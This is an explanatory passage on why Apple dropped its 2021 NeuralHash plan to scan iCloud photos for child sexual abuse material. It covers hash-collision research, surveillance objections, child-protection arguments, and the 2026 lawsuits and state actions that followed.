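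Apple (2023) replied the next day in a letter from Erik Neuenschwander, its director of user privacy and child safety. After consulting widely, Neuenschwander wrote, Apple had concluded that it could not build the system "without ultimately imperiling the security and privacy of our users". The reasons contrast sharply with what Apple had said two years earlier:

| Concern | Apple in August 2021 | Apple in August 2023 |
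|---|---|---|
| **Searching for other content** | Two organisations under different governments must supply each hash, and Apple will refuse requests to flag anything but CSAM | Scanning for one type of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance" |
| **Innocent customers** | The chance of wrongly flagging an account is below one in a trillion a year | Scanning systems are "not foolproof" |
| **Security** | The photo check is not a backdoor | Scanning would create new openings for data thieves |

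Neuenschwander asked how users could be sure that nobody had reconfigured a surveillance tool to look for political activity or religious persecution. Critics had asked Apple the same question in August 2021, and Apple had published its threat review largely to answer it. Neuenschwander didn't explain in the letter what was wrong with that earlier answer.

Some of the letter's arguments don't apply well to the 2021 design. Neuenschwander noted that data breaches had more than tripled between 2013 and 2021 and had exposed 1.1 billion personal records in 2021 alone. That is a good reason not to keep readable copies of everyone's photos on a server. But Apple's design was supposed to let the company match photos without reading them, and Neuenschwander didn't explain how thieves would have exploited that design.

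The letter's evidence about innocent people also comes from other platforms, where scanning had flagged parents for sharing ordinary pictures of their babies. Hash matching should flag a new baby photo only through a collision. Such mistakes are more typical of classifiers, programs that judge what a picture shows.

### How much did the collisions count?

The collisions may have contributed to the delay, which Apple announced 16 days after Cornelius's post. In the announcement, Apple listed researchers among those it had listened to and promised improvements. But people had objected to the plan over surveillance as soon as Apple announced it, and the delay came too soon after both the objections and the collisions to separate their effects.

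Other people's accounts of the decision differ. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel write that Apple withdrew after strong criticism over privacy and security, which could include the attacks on the hash. Goldman (2026) attributes the reversal to the quality of the hash, writing in *Apple Defeats Liability for Not Scanning iCloud Items for CSAM* that NeuralHash "apparently wasn't as good" as PhotoDNA. Goldman, a law professor, offers no evidence for this in a brief introduction to a court case, and Apple has not given it as a reason.

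Apple's next decision suggests that collisions were not the main obstacle. Apple could have addressed them by retraining NeuralHash, revising the second hash or raising the match threshold, and it had already told reporters that the extracted version was not the final one. Instead, after 15 months, it abandoned the whole approach.

The surveillance objection would have remained even if NeuralHash had no collisions. EFF had warned that the photo check would open a backdoor to more surveillance and censorship around the world and encourage authoritarian governments to demand more. A collision-free hash would detect a banned pamphlet as reliably as CSAM, so improving NeuralHash would have made the system more useful to a censor.

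Hal Abelson, Ross Anderson and twelve other computer scientists and security experts, including Schneier, made this case at length in *Bugs in our Pockets*, published in October 2021. Client-side scanning had attracted support because it seemed to offer a compromise in which messages stayed encrypted in transit but the police still learned about serious crimes, since the phone checked the content first. Abelson and colleagues replied that encryption protects little if software on the phone reads everything before encrypting it and can report what it finds. They regarded such scanning as bulk surveillance because it covers everyone, including people not suspected of anything.

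They also argued that the limits on such a system would come from policy rather than technology. A phone comparing hashes cannot determine what the listed pictures show, so a government that wanted to search for something else would need to change only the list. Apple replied in 2021 that its rules and reviewers would prevent this. That safeguard depends on whether a company can keep refusing a government that can pass laws or bar its products. By 2023, Apple itself was warning that a system designed for one government could require versions for other countries.

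Image matching has already spread from one kind of content to another, as the history in Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's study illustrates. YouTube was an early user of perceptual hashing, to find copyrighted material. PhotoDNA followed for CSAM, and the Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit, then worked with Farid to build a version called eGlyph for terrorist content. In 2018, eGlyph was searching YouTube for extremist videos. This is good evidence that the technology adapts easily to new targets, but weaker evidence about government pressure, because eGlyph searched a video-sharing site rather than private photo libraries.

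*Bugs in our Pockets* appeared after Apple announced the delay, so it can't have caused the delay, though it may have influenced the cancellation. The paper also cited attacks on perceptual hashes as a reason to doubt that scanning would catch many criminals.

The public record doesn't show how much weight Apple gave the collisions. Apple's stated reasons, and its decision to drop the system instead of repairing it, suggest that concerns about surveillance mattered more. But Apple had other reasons it might not have wanted to stress. The plan had damaged its reputation for privacy, and Access Now noted that some Apple employees had objected. The collisions may also have mattered indirectly, by making Apple's assurances look less reliable when it was asking customers to trust them.

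### The case for keeping it

Child-protection groups had wanted Apple to go ahead. On the day of the delay, Thorn (2021), a non-profit that fights child sexual abuse, said it was disappointed that Apple had paused without a new timeline, but still expected Apple to find a way to detect CSAM in iCloud Photos at scale. In the August 2023 email, Gardner, who had worked at Thorn for at least ten years, wrote that Apple's plan had promised to remove millions of abuse images and videos from iCloud. Gardner also argued that detection protects privacy, because the people in the images have a right to stop others from sharing those images.

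This last argument is strong, and the privacy objections don't answer it. A customer whose photos Apple scans by mistake may lose some privacy, but a survivor also loses privacy each time someone copies a picture of the abuse. The estimate of what the system would have achieved is less certain. NeuralHash worked only on still pictures, so it would not have found videos. It would also have missed any account with fewer matches than the threshold, and Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's results suggest it might have missed many altered copies.

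Nobody has published a reliable count of the CSAM in iCloud. The closest public figures are the numbers of reports that companies send to NCMEC. In 2023, Apple sent 267, Google 1.47 million and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, more than 30.6 million, according to the West Virginia Attorney General. Meta's services did not necessarily hold 115,000 times as much CSAM as Apple's, as the ratio of reports might suggest, because Meta looks for it and people share pictures more widely on social networks than from a photo library. Apple's figure is almost useless for estimating how much CSAM is in iCloud, since a company that doesn't look for it will find very little.

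### The class action in California

Two survivors, using the names Amy and Jessica, sued Apple in a federal court in California on behalf of a proposed class of 2,680 people, Diana Novak Jones reported for Reuters. They argued that iCloud was defectively designed because Apple could safely have added readily available tools for detecting known CSAM but chose not to.

Judge Noël Wise dismissed the case with prejudice in an order dated 13 July 2026, so the plaintiffs cannot file the same claims again (BNN Bloomberg, *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material*, 2026). Wise relied on Section 230, a 1996 US law that shields online services from liability for what their users post.

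The plaintiffs tried to avoid Section 230 by suing over the design of iCloud instead of over the pictures. Wise rejected this because a tool that detects CSAM has to examine what users upload. Deciding whether to use NeuralHash or PhotoDNA is therefore a decision about moderating other people's content, which Section 230 protects. That protection applied whether or not Apple knew that people were using iCloud for CSAM. Apple also had not broken its duty to report CSAM to NCMEC, because that duty applies only to material a company has found.

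Wise distinguished the claim from an earlier one against Twitter over a faulty system for reporting CSAM. A company can repair such a system without monitoring anyone's files. The Heat Initiative asked for both scanning and a way to report CSAM, and the reporting request therefore seems easier to pursue in court.

The ruling does not settle the technical dispute, because Wise did not have to decide whether Apple could have scanned safely, how often NeuralHash or PhotoDNA makes mistakes, or whether either can withstand deliberate attack. If the case had gone to trial, the plaintiffs would have had to defend their claim that safe tools were readily available against the research on collisions, including the 2026 attacks on PhotoDNA.

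Wise was unhappy with the result. No law prevents a company from looking for CSAM or requires it to, Wise wrote, so if lawmakers want Apple to act, they must pass a law requiring it. Wise accepted that such a law would reduce the privacy of millions of people, but called the abused children "the collateral damage of our ineffective legal landscape".

Goldman thought Wise had passed over this drawback too quickly, and pointed out that the opinion mentions encryption only twice. Goldman thought forcing Apple to scan private files would create a dangerous opening for bad actors, including governments that want to control their citizens. Apple made a similar argument in 2023. Goldman expected the case to go to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Hillary Nappi, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, said they were reviewing the ruling and considering their options. Nappi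 added that the decision made it more urgent to pass laws holding technology companies accountable for harm caused by their design choices.

### State governments

West Virginia sued Apple in state court on 19 February 2026 under consumer-protection law. Its attorney general, JB McCuskey, called it the first such case by a government agency. The state wants damages and an order requiring Apple to detect CSAM effectively, so a win could bring back some form of image matching.

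The state quotes an internal Apple message that described the company as the "greatest platform for distributing child porn". The message suggests that someone at Apple thought the problem was serious, but it doesn't measure how much CSAM iCloud holds.

Apple tried to move the case to federal court, arguing that it was acting under a federal officer when it reported CSAM to NCMEC, as federal law requires. According to the U.S. District Court's *Mem. Op. and Order Remanding Case* (2026), the judge rejected this argument on 7 July because merely complying with a law is not enough. Apple gave notice that it would appeal, according to WOAY's *Federal judge rules that West Virginia’s lawsuit against Apple will remain*. That dispute is only about which court hears the case. Section 230 also applies in state courts, so Apple can raise the defence that succeeded in California, although the West Virginia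 court doesn't have to follow Wise's reasoning. If the case gets as far as an exchange of internal documents, they might show why Apple dropped NeuralHash.

Kansas has also warned Apple that it is prepared to enforce its laws. Its attorney general, Kris Kobach, gave the warning in a March 2026 letter demanding safeguards for iCloud, according to the Kansas Attorney General's *Kobach Confronts Apple* (2026).

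### Scanning messages in Europe

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel write that the British government and the European Union have both proposed client-side scanning for encrypted services, so that the authorities could step in before anyone shared illegal material. A system that has to act before a picture is sent can hardly wait for 30 matches, so it would lose the threshold that did most to keep Apple's estimated false-alarm rate low.

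Error rates for single pictures would then matter a great deal. A service with WhatsApp's 2017 traffic that treated every match as an alert would raise a false alert about every 11 days at the rate claimed for PhotoDNA, which is one false match in 50 billion photos. With Apple's figures for NeuralHash, it would raise between 135 and 4,500 false alerts a day.

The European Commission gave the PhotoDNA figure to the European Parliament and the EU's member governments in its 2023 report, two years after Prokos and colleagues had published forged PhotoDNA matches.

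Members of the European Parliament and experts have publicly raised concerns about surveillance and the weaknesses of the technology, according to Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel. The scientists' 2026 open letter brought the newer findings on PhotoDNA into the debate.

### What is running now

Companies still use image matching widely. NCMEC, hundreds of technology companies and all of Microsoft's services use PhotoDNA. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel say their results hold for the version now in use. In the United States, each company decides for itself whether to scan.

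Apple took a different approach with Communication Safety, which it has turned on by default for all child accounts and extended to video. The phone checks what a child sends or receives for nudity, and offers a warning and help if it finds any. It doesn't compare pictures with a list, and Apple doesn't get access to them. This avoids most of the objections to the 2021 plan, but it doesn't address the plan's target, adults who store known abuse images.

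NeuralHash is still on Apple's devices, for a purpose Apple has not disclosed. When Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel reported the natural collisions to Apple, the company acknowledged the problems and told them it was investigating solutions. Apple would have little reason to repair an algorithm it had stopped using, so NeuralHash is probably still in use.
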